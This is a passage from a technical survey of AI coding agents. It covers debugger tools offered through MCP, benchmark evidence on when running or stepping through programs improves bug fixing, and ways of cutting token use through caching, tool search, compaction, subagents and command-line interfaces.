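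Debuggers can also print far more than a model should read, such as raw memory dumps. The model can therefore write a short Python script to process a debugger command's output. The script might follow a linked list or count damaged blocks. The harness runs it in a sandbox and adds only the result to the conversation.

After the model proposes a patch, DebugHarness corrects any wrong line numbers in it, recompiles the program, and runs the crashing input and the tests again. If something fails, DebugHarness sends a condensed version of the errors back to the model for another attempt.

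VulDebugger, an earlier agent that Liu, Ma and colleagues describe in *Agent That Debugs* (2025), derives a condition that must hold at the crash site to prevent the crash, and the model compares it with the actual values. In a libtiff bug, the condition was that `s` must be less than 8, and the call `run_to_line` showed that `s` was 8. One such call sets a breakpoint, runs the program and returns the variables, which saves several model queries. For a division by zero, the model moved up the call chain, finding the divisor already zero in each function, until it reached the one that had set it. VulDebugger fixed 60% of its 50 test cases.

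DebugHarness puts its diagnostic advice in the prompt, but a server could build such advice into its tools. *Diagnostic Analysis Patterns as MCP Tools for Agentic Diagnostics* proposes tools that each carry out a diagnostic method, such as grouping the call stacks of all threads in a crash dump and picking out the unusual one. Each tool would return its evidence, its limitations and a suggestion for which tool to use next. The paper works through a scenario but does not test the tools. It also discusses MCP's sampling feature, which is now deprecated, as an option.

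### How much of the gain comes from the debugger?

Sun and colleagues evaluated DebugHarness on SEC-bench, a set of 200 real vulnerabilities in 29 open-source C and C++ projects. A patch counts as a success if it passes the benchmark's validation, which checks the crashing input. With DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model from late 2025, the full system fixed 179 of them at an average cost of $0.09. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 185 and GLM-5 fixed 189. Removing tools from the DeepSeek version lowered the score:

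| Version | Fixed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Full DebugHarness | 179 | 89.5% |
| GDB only, without rr or pwndbg | 164 | 82.0% |
| No debugger | 154 | 77.0% |

Sun and colleagues report that both reduced versions did significantly worse than the full one. But the difference between the lower two rows is not significant by the same test, because a gap of ten tasks would arise by chance about one time in five. The evidence for rr and pwndbg together is therefore stronger than the evidence for plain GDB, which fits pdb's poor results in Xiang and colleagues' experiment.

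The debugging tools helped most with null pointer errors, where the program uses an address of zero. They raised the success rate from 70.8% to 90.8% for these errors and from 70.6% to 86.7% for use-after-free errors. The rate hardly changed for stack buffer overflows, since the sanitizer's report usually contains enough information to fix them.

The version without a debugger fixed five vulnerabilities that the version with one did not. Most of the five involved compiler optimisation. An optimising compiler reorders instructions and keeps some variables out of memory, so the debugger may show the wrong line or no value for a variable, and the model bases its diagnosis on that output. Sun and colleagues suggest changing the compiler's settings for the debugging run.

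The comparison with other agents is less reliable. The strongest competitor, VulnResolver, scored 67.5% and PatchAgent scored 57.5%, both with the same DeepSeek model. Sun and colleagues took these scores from earlier work that used only 80 of the 200 tasks, while DebugHarness's 89.5% covers all 200. If the 80 were harder than average, the lead is overstated. The debugger also accounts for only part of the lead, because DebugHarness scored 77.0% without any debugger. The advice by crash type and the rest of the harness must explain much of the difference.

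rr replays what really happened, but some recorders save only part of a run. *LLM as an Execution Estimator* (2025) worked with traces of Java programs that store each variable to a depth of one layer, so a change deep inside an object leaves no record. Its tool, RecovSlicing, uses a language model to infer the missing links between values. On Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs, this raised the success rate of an automatic debugger from 0.73 to 0.89. The inferred links are still guesses, which a replay in rr would not need.

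### Where the paused program lives

A server that loses a parsed codebase can parse it again, but a paused program is harder to replace because it is a process on one machine, with its own memory, open files and current line. The server has to keep that process alive between calls and give the model a handle to it, such as `dbg_5e90`.

Alexander recommends that servers state in the tool description when a handle expires and provide a tool that destroys what the handle refers to. Both are especially important for a debugger, because a forgotten process keeps using memory. Someone who obtains the handle may also be able to run code in the program, since debugger commands usually allow this. A server with user accounts should therefore check on every call that the handle belongs to the caller. A server without accounts can only check that the caller has the handle, so Alexander recommends including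 at least 128 random bits in it.

Debugger handles stay in the saved conversation, so if a user reopens it a week later, the model will still see `dbg_5e90`, although the process has probably ended. If the tool reports that the process has ended, the model can start a new session, but an "invalid argument" error may lead it to retry the call.

ADI's design suggests a way around some of this. It reruns the program for each trace, so no paused process has to survive between commands. A server could save the three parts of Σ and the start command in shared storage, and any copy of the server could then continue the session. An rr recording is stored on disk, so a server that loses its replay could open another. Neither idea has been tested under MCP. DebugHarness avoids the issue by running its debugging server on the same machine over stdio.

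Over HTTP, a broken connection can do more damage, because Model Context Protocol requires the client to send the interrupted request again. Suppose the dash-drawing program is paused on line 17, before the `puts`:

1. The agent calls `next`, and the server advances the program to line 18.
2. The connection breaks before the reply arrives.
3. The client sends `next` again, with a new identifier.
4. The server has no way to recognise the repeat, so it steps over `fill`. The overflow happens, and the program stops on line 19.

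The agent asked for one step, but the program took two. This failure is inferred from the specification, and no one has reported it. A model might notice that it had skipped line 18, but probably not inside a loop, where the same lines run repeatedly.

The cancellation rule does not prevent this, because a single step will often have finished before the server can stop it. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) tells the server to treat a closed stream as a cancelled request and to stop work as soon as practical. For a long `continue`, the rule does not specify whether the server should pause the program or kill it. Pausing is safer because the agent can still inspect the program's state.

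A server could guard against double steps by numbering each stop. The agent would call `next` with the number of the last stop it saw, and if the program had already moved on, the server would report the current position without stepping. Commands that name a destination are already safer to repeat. ADI's `step-into` for `_cstack#2` leads to the same call no matter how many times it is sent, while a repeated `continue` would skip a match.

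Models also send commands that make no sense in the current state, such as `next` after the program has exited. DebugHarness checks commands before it passes them on. *InspectCoder* (2025) describes a similar layer for Python's debugger. The layer reports the current execution state to the model and blocks commands that are invalid in that state.

### Fuzzers, profilers and tracers

A fuzzer runs a program on large numbers of generated inputs and keeps those that make it crash. Almost any number above 16 would crash the dash-drawing program when it is built with AddressSanitizer. Fuzzers can supply the crashing input that DebugHarness needs to start. They should also be simpler to offer through MCP than a debugger, because the agent only has to start a job and later collect a file, which suits the protocol's Tasks extension.

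Researchers have tested agents together with fuzzers. These tests covered whole systems, so they do not show what MCP contributes. *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026) evaluates a team of agents on vulnerabilities from the 2025 final of AIxCC, a US government contest for automated security tools. It relies on sanitizer-detected crashes to confirm each vulnerability. For every challenge, the researchers gave the system the fuzzer and sanitizer known to expose the bug, so the test did not measure whether the agents could choose them. One comparison system, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.5, received the same fuzzer and sanitizer and up to two hours of human guidance per challenge.

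Sun and colleagues plan to add profiling and tracing through Valgrind, which checks how a program uses memory, and strace, which logs the program's requests to the operating system. They have no results with these tools yet. Each tool would run as its own MCP server, so the harness would not need to change.

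## When does running the program improve the agent's answers?

Nearly all coding agents run programs, but they do it in different ways, and studies of "dynamic analysis" often lump these together. The dash-drawing program shows the difference:

- Running a test means building the program with AddressSanitizer, passing it 40 and reading the report. The agent learns whether the program fails and where.
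- A probe is a short piece of code that the agent writes to answer one question, such as a script that calls `line_width("40")` and prints the result.
- Stepping means pausing the program in a debugger, for instance on line 11, and moving through it statement by statement.

In the 2026 experiments on Python, strong models got most of the benefit of running the program from tests and probes, and stepping through it in a debugger added little. Debuggers probably help more with memory errors in large C and C++ programs.

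### Debuggers in 2025

*debug-gym* (Yuan, Moss and colleagues, 2025) compared three versions of an agent on the bugs in SWE-bench Lite. The baseline could view files, edit them and run the tests, but had no shell. The second version had the Python debugger pdb from the start, and the third received it only after its fifth edit. The table shows the share of bugs each version fixed, averaged over three runs.

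| Model | No pdb | pdb from the start | pdb after five edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19.1% | 17.2% | 23.6% |
| o1-preview | 10.7% | 30.2% | 30.8% |
| o3-mini | 8.5% | 22.1% | 19.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37.2% | 48.4% | 52.1% |

GPT-4o's loss of 1.9 points is smaller than the standard deviation between its baseline runs (2.4 points), so pdb may not have hurt it here. The loss was clearer on Aider, a set of 133 short programming exercises, where GPT-4o fell from 76.4% to 69.7%.

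The reasoning models gained 11 to 20 points, but the baseline makes these gains hard to interpret. The agent had no shell, so it could not run a separate script to inspect values. It could still add a print statement to the code and run the tests, but each edit counted towards a limit of ten, whereas pdb showed values without an edit. In one small task, a test expected a total of 10.225 to round to 10.23. Claude 3.7 Sonnet used pdb to evaluate `round(10.225, 2)`, saw the mismatch and changed the rounding, all without stepping through the code.

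*InspectCoder*, also from 2025, shows how badly a model can handle a raw debugger. In its main test, the full system repaired 67.9% of 607 faulty Python solutions that the model Qwen2.5-Max had written itself. With direct access to pdb, the repair rate dropped to 25.7%. The paper's text puts the difference at only 5.44%, but the 25.7% in its results table agrees with the other figures there. Direct pdb access also did worse than the closest thing to having no debugger, a version in which a model made up the debugger's output (58.9%).

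The full system did better because of InspectWare, a layer of software between the model and pdb. After a crash, pdb enters post-mortem mode, where the program has stopped and the user can only inspect its final state. Models failed to keep track of the mode and tried to set breakpoints, which corrupted the session. pdb's long output also confused them. InspectWare sorts each session into one of five states (start, paused, runtime error, post-mortem and done) and rejects commands that do not fit the current one. It adds the chain of calls and the active breakpoints to the model's prompt, shortens the output, and deletes each breakpoint once the program reaches it.

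The model can also run its own code inside the paused program. In one bug, `map(int, T1)` failed with a type error. The model printed `T1`, found one tuple nested inside another, flattened it and resumed the program. The program finished without an error, which confirmed the diagnosis before the model edited any files.

InspectWare has no command for moving to the next line. The model sets breakpoints, continues, restarts and runs code at each pause, and running code made up about half of its actions. InspectCoder is therefore closer to running test code inside a paused program than to stepping through it. Controlling the debugger also mattered less than one might infer from the drop to 25.7%, since LDB, an earlier method that records variables during a run and gives the model the log, repaired up to 64.6% of the same bugs.

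### The October 2026 experiment

*Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?* tests much stronger models on a narrower task, which is to name the faulty line. Its researchers took 150 LeetCode problems with correct Python solutions and introduced single-line faults of five types:

- a number that is off by one
- a wrong arithmetic operator
- a wrong logical or comparison operator
- a wrong variable
- a constant in place of the returned expression

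They kept 610 faulty programs, based on 144 of the solutions.

The models had probably seen many of these solutions in training, so the researchers also rewrote each faulty program in up to five ways that preserve its behaviour. One renames the variables, another restructures loops and conditions, and a third adds dead code and misleading comments. They kept a rewritten version only if it failed on the same test assertion as the original and correcting the one faulty expression fixed it. This left 3,022 rewritten programs.

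Three models then searched for each fault: OpenAI's Sol 6.1 and Luna 6, and the open-weight Qwen 3.8 with 27 billion parameters. They received the problem description and the code, but not the tests. In one setting they had no tools. In another they could choose to run probe scripts and use a debugger. In the last, the prompt told them to use these tools before deciding. Two runs per program and setting gave 65,376 runs in total. The table gives the results on the rewritten programs, with the average number of tokens per run.

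| Model | No tools | Free choice | Told to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna 6 | 96.7%, 2,000 | 98.2%, 3,300 | 98.8%, 55,000 |
| Qwen 3.8 | 97.9%, 5,000 | 99.1%, 38,300 | 99.2%, 73,500 |
| Sol 6.1 | 99.9%, 1,700 | 99.9%, 4,900 | 99.9%, 32,200 |

The instruction to use tools removed 63% of Luna 6's remaining errors and 61% of Qwen 3.8's. These are large shares of very small numbers, 2.1 and 1.3 percentage points. Token use rose by a factor of 14.7 to 27.0 across the three models, but this still cost less than three cents per run because providers charge less for text that a model has already processed. Sol 6.1 had almost no room to improve. Without tools, it was faster and more accurate than the other two models with tools.

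Running the program helped the models avoid mistaking unusual but correct code for a bug. Renaming variables or adding dead code hardly reduced their accuracy, but restructuring the code did, mostly because it turned conditions such as `if a > b` into `if not (not a > b)`. The models knew that the program contained one bug, and the double negation looked like it. In the two kinds of rewritten program that contained such conditions, Luna 6 and Qwen 3.8 blamed one of them in about 70% of their new errors, although these conditions made up less than 8% of the lines. Running the code shows at once that such a condition behaves normally.

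When free to choose, the agents took a debugger action in only 0.2% to 6.2% of runs on the rewritten programs. Sol 6.1 and Qwen 3.8 ran only probe scripts in more than 93% of runs. Luna 6 used no tool in 88% of its runs and still improved by 1.5 points, but about half of this gain came from runs in which it executed nothing. Some of the benefit therefore came from something other than running the program, possibly the longer prompt or chance.

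Explicitly telling Qwen 3.8 to use the tools gave no measurable improvement over leaving the choice to the model. For Luna 6, the same instruction added 0.6 points but used about 17 times as many tokens. Neither comparison isolates the effect of stepping through the program, because the experiment had no setting with probes but no debugger.

### How far the result reaches

The original solutions have a median length of 8 lines for the easy problems and 19 for the hard ones. Each problem comes with a full description of what the program should do, and the prompt specifies that there is exactly one fault. An agent working from a bug report for a real project has none of these advantages.

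Models have also become much better at predicting the output of short programs without running them. The October study cites results on CRUXEval, a test that asks for the output of Python functions of 3 to 13 lines. Earlier models got 46% to 81% right, and recent ones get 93% to 98%, so running code of that size adds little. The study also cites a repair experiment on deliberately obscured LeetCode programs, in which the stronger model again gained less from optional probes and debugging. GPT-5.4 rose only from 91.3% to 91.7%, while Qwen 3.6 rose from 78.0% to 94.8%.

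### Whole repositories

*Pdb or Not to Be*, from November 2026, compares the tools on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, using two open-weight models and three runs per configuration. Every agent could run the tests, and agents with the shell could also run any other probe. The pdb-only agent could run Python scripts only for setup, and it had to use the debugger before it could edit a file.

| Tools | Nemotron 3 Ultra | GPT-OSS-120B |
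|---|---|---|
| Shell only | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| pdb only | 49.6% | 40.3% |
| Shell and pdb | 58.1% | 57.9% |

Taking away the shell did real damage, while adding pdb to it made a difference of less than 1.5 points. Yuan and colleagues saw much larger gains from pdb, but their agents had no shell. The models and harnesses differ too, yet the contrast suggests that much of the gain in debug-gym came from an easier way to inspect values. A debugger could still be worth having if it solved different bugs from the ones a shell solves. To test this, the researchers compared two shell runs with one shell run plus one pdb run. Suppose that, on some task, the shell agent succeeds in *a* of its three runs and the pdb agent in *b*. The chance that at least one of two runs succeeds is then:

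```
one shell run and one pdb run:  1 − (3 − a)(3 − b) / 9
two shell runs:                 1 − (pairs of failed shell runs) / 3
```

Averaged over all tasks, two shell runs solved 62.7% with Nemotron and 64.7% with GPT-OSS, while one shell run paired with one pdb run solved 60.3% and 60.0%. An early trial with a single run of each agent had suggested that mixing them would help. In that trial, Nemotron solved 57.0% with pdb and 55.6% with the shell, and each agent solved some tasks that the other missed. Most of these differences were due to chance, which is a reason to distrust single-run comparisons of debugging tools, including several from 2025.

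*Debug2Fix* (Garg and Huang, 2026) reports much larger gains from a different arrangement, in which only a subagent uses the debugger. The main agent asks it a question, such as what value a variable has at a certain line during a certain test. The subagent starts the program, sets breakpoints, inspects values for up to 25 steps and returns an answer with its evidence. The table shows the share of 186 Java bugs fixed.

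| Setup | GPT-5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debugger | 60.2% | 71.0% | 75.7% |
| Debugger tools for the main agent | 60.8% | 70.4% | 64.5% |
| Debugging subagent | 64.0% | 76.1% | 78.0% |
| Subagent, and no edits before using it | 73.1% | 82.3% | 85.5% |

Sonnet's score dropped to 64.5% with a raw debugger, but the loss came from tasks in which the agent never opened it. The agent used the debugger tools on only 17 tasks and solved 14 of them, while the baseline solved 11 of the same 17, so the drop isn't proof that a raw debugger does harm.

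The large gains in the last row depend on a rule that blocks editing until the agent has consulted the subagent. The rule forces the agent to diagnose the bug before changing anything, which could help with any tool. Garg and Huang did not try the same rule with tests or probes, so the debugger's own share of the gain is unknown. On 400 Python tasks without the rule, Sonnet consulted the subagent 8% of the time and gained 0.8 points. *Pdb or Not to Be* also tested a subagent of this kind, with one run per model on Python tasks, and the agent with the subagent scored three to five points below the plain shell agent.

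Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Doctor*, separate running a test from examining what happens during the run. They first replaced the step in which an agent writes its own test for the reported bug with each of three specialised test generators. On 100 tasks with GPT-5.4, the original agent fixed 74 bugs and the modified ones fixed 71, 71 and 73. In one failure, the bug made Django, a Python web framework, display Chinese text as escape codes on two kinds of page. The generated test checked only one kind, and the agent fixed that kind, saw the test pass and stopped.

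SWE-Doctor instead writes a test for each behaviour that the bug report mentions, then has a debugging agent examine each failing run. The agent can use pdb, probes or a shell, and SWE-Doctor rejects any diagnosis that lacks evidence from a run. Across five models, SWE-Doctor fixed an average of 59.4% of 107 Python bugs from SWE-bench Pro, while the base agent alone fixed 50.5%. The average cost per bug rose from $0.52 to $0.64. On the easier SWE-bench Verified, the gain was 2.0 percentage points and the cost almost doubled.

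In a smaller experiment on 50 tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, removing the diagnosis step lowered the score from 56% to 48%, a difference of four bugs. The step made no difference when the generated test was correct, but it raised the score from 40.6% to 53.1% when the test was faulty and would have failed even after a proper fix. The evidence is thin, but the result makes sense, because the agent can already tell from a correct test when it has succeeded, while a faulty test is useful only if someone looks at what the program did.

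### Memory errors in large C and C++ programs

These repository tests used Python and Java, which manage memory automatically. In C and C++, the programmer manages memory, which changes how useful each way of running a program is.

A test run gives more information in C if the build includes a sanitizer. An out-of-bounds write is an error in any program, so the sanitizer can report it even when the agent doesn't know what the program is supposed to compute. The agent needs that knowledge to find a fault in a LeetCode solution.

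Probes are harder to write in C than in Python. A Python script can import one function and call it, but a C probe has to compile against the project and build whatever data structures the function expects. Adding a print statement to a C program requires recompiling it, and the change can alter timing or memory layout enough to hide the bug.

Stepping, especially backwards, helps more when the crash is far from the mistake that caused it, as in the mruby bug. Someone reading the source would have to consider every place that might have changed the stale memory, whereas a watchpoint in a recorded run finds the place that did.

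The best evidence that debugging tools help is the DebugHarness ablation, in which they added 12.5 points with DeepSeek-V3.2, even though the version without them also had the sanitizer's report. The October 2026 study notes that its results may not apply to large codebases, because the relevant state may not fit in the model's context.

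## What takes up the agent's context, and how is it kept small?

In a long session, most of the text a model processes is repeated, because the harness resends the whole conversation each time the model chooses an action. Developers shrink the context by loading fewer tool definitions, filtering results before the model sees them, and shortening old history. Some of these methods have cut token use by more than half, but a shortened result can leave out the condition that decides whether a bug is real.

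### GGML in tokens

GGML's 246,000 lines come to at most 3 million tokens at 10 to 12 tokens per line, far fewer than the "hundreds of millions" that Lekssays gives.

Counting tokens every time the model processes them does give a number that large. If an agent read GGML in 246 chunks of 1,000 lines and kept each chunk in its conversation, the model would process the first chunk 246 times, the next one 245 times, and so on, for a total of about 365 million tokens. Lekssays may have meant something like this, but the paper describes loading the repository, and loading it once takes about 3 million tokens.

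### A session of thirty steps

The same effect drives the cost of ordinary sessions. Suppose an agent starts with 5,000 tokens of instructions and 50 tool definitions of 200 tokens each, the average that *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* uses in its own estimate. At each step the model writes 500 tokens and receives a 2,000-token result. After 30 steps, the totals are:

| Part of the prompt | Tokens in the last prompt | Tokens processed over 30 steps |
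|---|---|---|
| Instructions and request | 5,000 | 150,000 |
| Tool definitions | 10,000 | 300,000 |
| Tool results | 58,000 | 870,000 |
| The model's own messages | 14,500 | 217,500 |
| Total | 87,500 | 1,537,500 |

The last prompt fits easily into any current window, but the model has processed 1.5 million tokens to get there. With a fixed part of F tokens and growth of g tokens per step, the total over n steps is:

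```
total = n × F + g × n(n − 1) / 2
```

Because of the formula's second term, a session twice as long uses more than twice as many tokens. Sixty steps would take 5.3 million tokens, about 3.5 times as many as thirty steps. A large result also adds more tokens the earlier it arrives. In a 30-step session, a 5,000-token result that arrives at the first step goes through the model 29 more times, which adds 145,000 tokens, while the same result at step 29 adds only 5,000.

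### Prompt caching

Providers charge less for the beginning of a prompt if they have recently processed a prompt that begins the same way. With a 90% discount, the 30-step session would cost as much as about 232,500 full-price tokens, or 15% of the uncached price, ignoring any fee for storing the cache. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent sessions used to build the study processed 1.66 billion input tokens, 97.1% of which came from the cache.

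A cache covers a prompt only up to the first difference from the cached text. Tool definitions usually sit near the start, so if a server lists its tools in a different order after a reconnection, everything after them counts as new text. At step 25 of the example session, the prompt would then be billed as 75,000 full-price tokens, compared with the equivalent of 9,750 with an intact cache. Under the July 2026 specification, servers return their lists in a deterministic order, together with the hints on how long a client may reuse them, so that prompt caches stay stable across reconnections (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

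Caching lowers the price only. Cached tokens still fill the window, and they can still distract the model.

### Fewer tools, or tools on demand

The example's 200 tokens per definition is modest. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* describes a setup of five servers whose 58 tools take up about 55,000 tokens before the user types anything. *Tool Attention Is All You Need* (2026) gives the same total for GitHub's full server alone, with 93 tools. Tool count doesn't reliably predict token count. Anthropic counts 21,000 tokens for 11 Slack tools, while *Tool Attention Is All You Need* gives about 2,000 for a Slack server of 10 to 15 tools. At these rates, codebadger's 27 tools might take from 5,000 to 50,000 tokens.

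One remedy is to offer fewer, broader tools. Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, tested agents on business software through publicly available MCP servers. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, agents completed 55.6% of tasks on a platform whose server had 7 general tools for reading and changing any kind of record, and 11.5% on a platform whose server had 83 narrow tools. The number of tools alone does not explain this gap, because the platforms also differ in difficulty and agents completed 45.2% of tasks with a third server that had 81 tools. In a more direct test, the researchers gave the agent a single tool that could send any request to the platform, which closed most of the gap between the MCP agents and agents with a terminal.

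The nearest equivalent for an analyser is probably a broad typed form like the one in Narasimhan's experiment, because models know common web interfaces much better than Joern's query language.

The other remedy, tool search, keeps all the tools but loads their definitions on demand. The prompt initially contains one search tool. When the model searches for "taint", the harness adds the full definitions of the few tools that match. It adds them at the end of the conversation, so the cached beginning stays intact. In Anthropic's example, the starting context fell from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700, and the smaller figure includes the definitions the agent looked up.

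*Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (2026) reports a larger reduction at PayPal, from 140,200 tokens of tool definitions per session to 1,300. Each search then adds definitions (about 2,500 tokens for five tools) and takes about half a second.

Tool search may also help the model choose the right tool, because it sees fewer similar ones at once. In Anthropic's internal tests with large tool libraries, Claude Opus 4's score rose from 49% to 74% with tool search, and Claude Opus 4.5's rose from 79.5% to 88.1%. Both models date from 2025, and Anthropic was testing its own product. Anthropic says the benefit is smaller for libraries of fewer than ten tools.

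An agent will not search for a kind of tool it does not know exists, such as a program slicer. Anthropic therefore suggests naming the available kinds of tools in the instructions and always loading the three to five most used tools.

### Letting the model write code that calls tools

With ordinary tool calls, every result enters the conversation, even if the model needs only a small part of it. The alternative is to let the model write a program that calls the tools, and to return only what the program prints. Suppose the taint server from the earlier example also had tools for listing calls and finding comparisons. The model could check every `memset` in a project at once:

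```python
unsafe = []
for call in list_calls("prj_8f2c41", "memset"):
    paths = find_taint_paths("prj_8f2c41", "main:argv", call.length)
    if paths and not find_checks("prj_8f2c41", call.length):
        unsafe.append(call.location)
print(unsafe)
```

GGML has more than 300 potentially dangerous operations. If each check returned 500 tokens, checking them one by one would add more than 150,000 tokens to the conversation, whereas the script adds a short list.

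The filter can also discard the answer. On the dash-drawing program, this script prints an empty list because `find_checks` returns the comparison on line 7, `if (n < 0)`, and the script treats any comparison as a safeguard. A model that had read the path itself could have noticed that line 7 only rules out negative numbers.

Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* gives the best-known figure for this technique, a drop in an agent's token use from 150,000 to 2,000. That figure comes from a single worked example, in which the agent saves tokens by loading only the tool definitions it needs. On complex research tasks, Anthropic measured a smaller reduction, from 43,588 to 27,297 tokens (37%). Accuracy on one benchmark rose from 46.5% to 51.2%.

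*The Devil Is in the Interface* (Xu, Saghir and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for coding agents. The study ran three models on 65 real GitHub issues, ten times per issue, with six sets of tools that could all do roughly the same things. Agents that acted only by writing Python solved about as many issues as agents with only a shell, but took 41.6% fewer steps and used 56.3% fewer tokens. The Python agents combined several operations into one action, so the model had to reread the conversation less often. However, they were somewhat less consistent. With Qwen3Coder-30B, the weakest model, the estimated chance that five attempts at the same issue would all succeed fell from 4.6% to 1.6%.

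Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution*, also found that models used fewer tokens and finished sooner when they wrote code to call tools on ten MCP servers. But the harness then has to run code written by a model, which requires a sandbox and gives attackers more opportunities.

### Caps and pages

A server can shorten results without involving the model. Program slicing does this by design, and DebugHarness's scripts condense a debugger's output before the model sees it. If every result in the 30-step session were 1,000 tokens instead of 2,000, the model would process 435,000 fewer tokens. CodeGraph's long results cancelled out the savings from making fewer tool calls.

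A model may mistake a shortened list of findings for a complete one, as with codebadger's cap on taint flows. The server should therefore return the total number of findings and an identifier for the next page, and put the most suspicious paths first. Within a path, the steps that test or change a value matter most. A path shortened to "`argv` (16) … `memset` (11)" still shows that input reaches the write, but it no longer shows where to look for a check.

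### Summarising the conversation

When the context window fills up, most harnesses replace older history with a shorter version, usually a summary written by the model. This is called compaction. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites reductions of 26% to 54% in the largest prompt of a session, along with higher success rates, on three benchmarks of app use, office work and question answering. It warns that the results may not carry over to coding agents, since none of the benchmarks involved code.

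*KVMem* (2026) explains why no summary can be completely safe. Let C(H) be the summary of a history H. A summary is shorter than the history, so two different histories can produce the same one:

```
C(H1) = C(H2),  although H1 ≠ H2
```

The agent can't answer a later question from the summary if the answer depends on the difference between H1 and H2. For example, line 7 of the dash-drawing program might be `if (n < 0) n = 0;` in one version and `if (n > 16) n = 16;` in another, and an agent might summarize both as "`argv` reaches `memset`; `line_width` checks the value first." The first version has the overflow and the second does not, although it mishandles negative numbers. The agent would have to reopen line 7 to tell them apart, but the summary gives it little reason to.

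Summaries can lose decisions as well as facts. Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, examined a coding session in which an agent running Qwen3.8-27B found a way to do exactly what the user wanted, but the harness summarised the conversation before the agent had built anything. The agent had stated its decision only in its private reasoning, which the summariser did not receive. After the summary, the agent built a workaround and wrongly told the user that the original approach was impossible.

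Woolford and Suzuki restarted the session from just before the summary, 35 times with each of three compaction methods. One was the harness's default summary, and another was a popular extension that shortens the history by fixed rules. The third, their own design, keeps every user message and all of the agent's visible text, cuts each tool call to one line, and drops the tool results. It also tells the agent what kinds of content are missing and how to recover them. Agents kept to their original plan about twice as often with this method as with either of the others. With no compaction, they kept to it in all 15 runs. Woolford and Suzuki tested only one case, which they picked because it had gone wrong, but a second model, GPT-6.1 Terra, showed the same pattern.

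Dropping old tool results while keeping the rest of the context seems a sensible default for analysis work. Woolford and Suzuki cite an earlier experiment on SWE-bench Verified in which this matched model-written summaries in both cost and solved tasks. The agent can also easily recover an analyser's results by repeating the query, as long as it still has the handle and the code has not changed. It cannot recover a user's instructions this way. According to research that Woolford and Suzuki review, compaction tends to preserve instructions about what to build and lose those about what to avoid, such as "do not touch the test directory".

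### Subagents and saved notes

A subagent works in its own conversation and returns only its answer, which avoids some of the repeated reading. In the 30-step session, the growing history accounts for about 1.09 million of the tokens processed. If three subagents took ten steps each, their histories would account for about 340,000, before counting the main agent's own steps.

One of the toolsets that Xu and colleagues tested included a subagent that searched the code in response to plain-English requests. It found at least 11% more of the relevant files than shell searches did, but also returned more irrelevant ones. The main agent sees only the subagent's conclusion, so it misses any condition that the subagent overlooked, just as it would miss a condition left out of a summary.

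An agent can save notes to disk and use them in later sessions without keeping them in the context window in the meantime. Bechard and colleagues let an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 keep a folder of notes while it worked through their tasks in order. The notes mostly recorded pitfalls, such as which field name the system actually expects.

| Platform | Change in cost per task | Change in success rate |
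|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow | −43.7% | +3.4 points |
| ERPNext | −23.9% | +5.3 points |
| GitLab | from $0.28 to $0.31 | +1.6 points |

The model already knew GitLab well, so it had little to write down. Notes should therefore be most useful for obscure analysers, where an agent could record a Joern query that worked. QLCoder gets a similar benefit from reference material prepared in advance. Wang and colleagues note that its searchable store can hold tens of thousands of documents, and the agent fetches only a few at a time.

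### MCP or a plain command line?

Some developers avoid the overhead of tool definitions by giving the agent a shell and a folder of instructions, often called a skill, which it opens only when it needs it. The model already knows common programs, so the prompt does not have to describe them. Commands also combine easily. The following line runs Semgrep and passes its output to jq, a program that extracts data from JSON:

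```
semgrep --json src/ | jq '.results | length'
```

Only the number of findings reaches the model. In *Code execution with MCP*, a short comment on Anthropic's article of the same name, Willison (2025) reported in November that he no longer used MCP at all for coding agents because command-line tools worked better.

By July 2026 Willison had partly changed his position. He argued that a shell with internet access is risky and needs a strong model to operate it, whereas MCP tools are easier to audit and control, and simple enough for small models that run on a laptop. *MCP vs CLI for AI Agents* (2026) adds that an MCP server can check arguments against a schema and limit how often each user calls it. It also argues that command-line agents need their own instructions about commands and error handling, and that loading tool definitions on demand removes much of the difference in token use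 between MCP and the command line.

Three controlled comparisons from 2026 test parts of this dispute. In the August study, Alier Forment and colleagues gave agents one task on GitHub, which included finding an issue, patching a file and opening a pull request. They ran it with five models in seven harnesses, using both GitHub's MCP server and its command-line program where possible. In 13 pairs of runs with the same model and harness, the MCP run used between 0.43 and 29 times as many tokens as the command-line run, with a median of 0.93. Token use typically differed by a factor of 1.5 between repeated runs of the same setup, so most of these ratios are indistinguishable from noise. Agents completed the task equally often with both interfaces.

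The harness mattered far more. Two minimal harnesses without MCP support used 5 to 28 times fewer tokens than the others, even when all of them worked from the command line. Among the MCP runs, the one harness that loaded definitions on demand used a median of 71,000 tokens, compared with 217,000 for the four that sent all 44 definitions with every request. Only one harness loaded definitions on demand, so other differences between the harnesses could explain the gap.

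Shi, Pang and Li (2026), in *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors*, removed the harness from the comparison by giving agents the same actions as either MCP-style tools or commands. They tested six models on simulated housework, online shopping and science experiments. MCP scored higher in 8 of the 18 model-task combinations and the command line in 10. The better interface could vary by task even for the same model. Qwen3-14B scored 20.1 with MCP and 56.7 with commands on housework, but 64.4 with MCP and 59.5 with commands on shopping.

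In April, Bechard and colleagues had found a large and consistent gap on 729 business-software tasks:

| Model | Ready-made MCP server | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.9%, $0.51 | 72.7%, $0.56 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.2%, $0.58 | 78.7%, $1.22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.8%, $0.23 | 73.5%, $0.19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1%, $0.11 | 77.5%, $0.09 |

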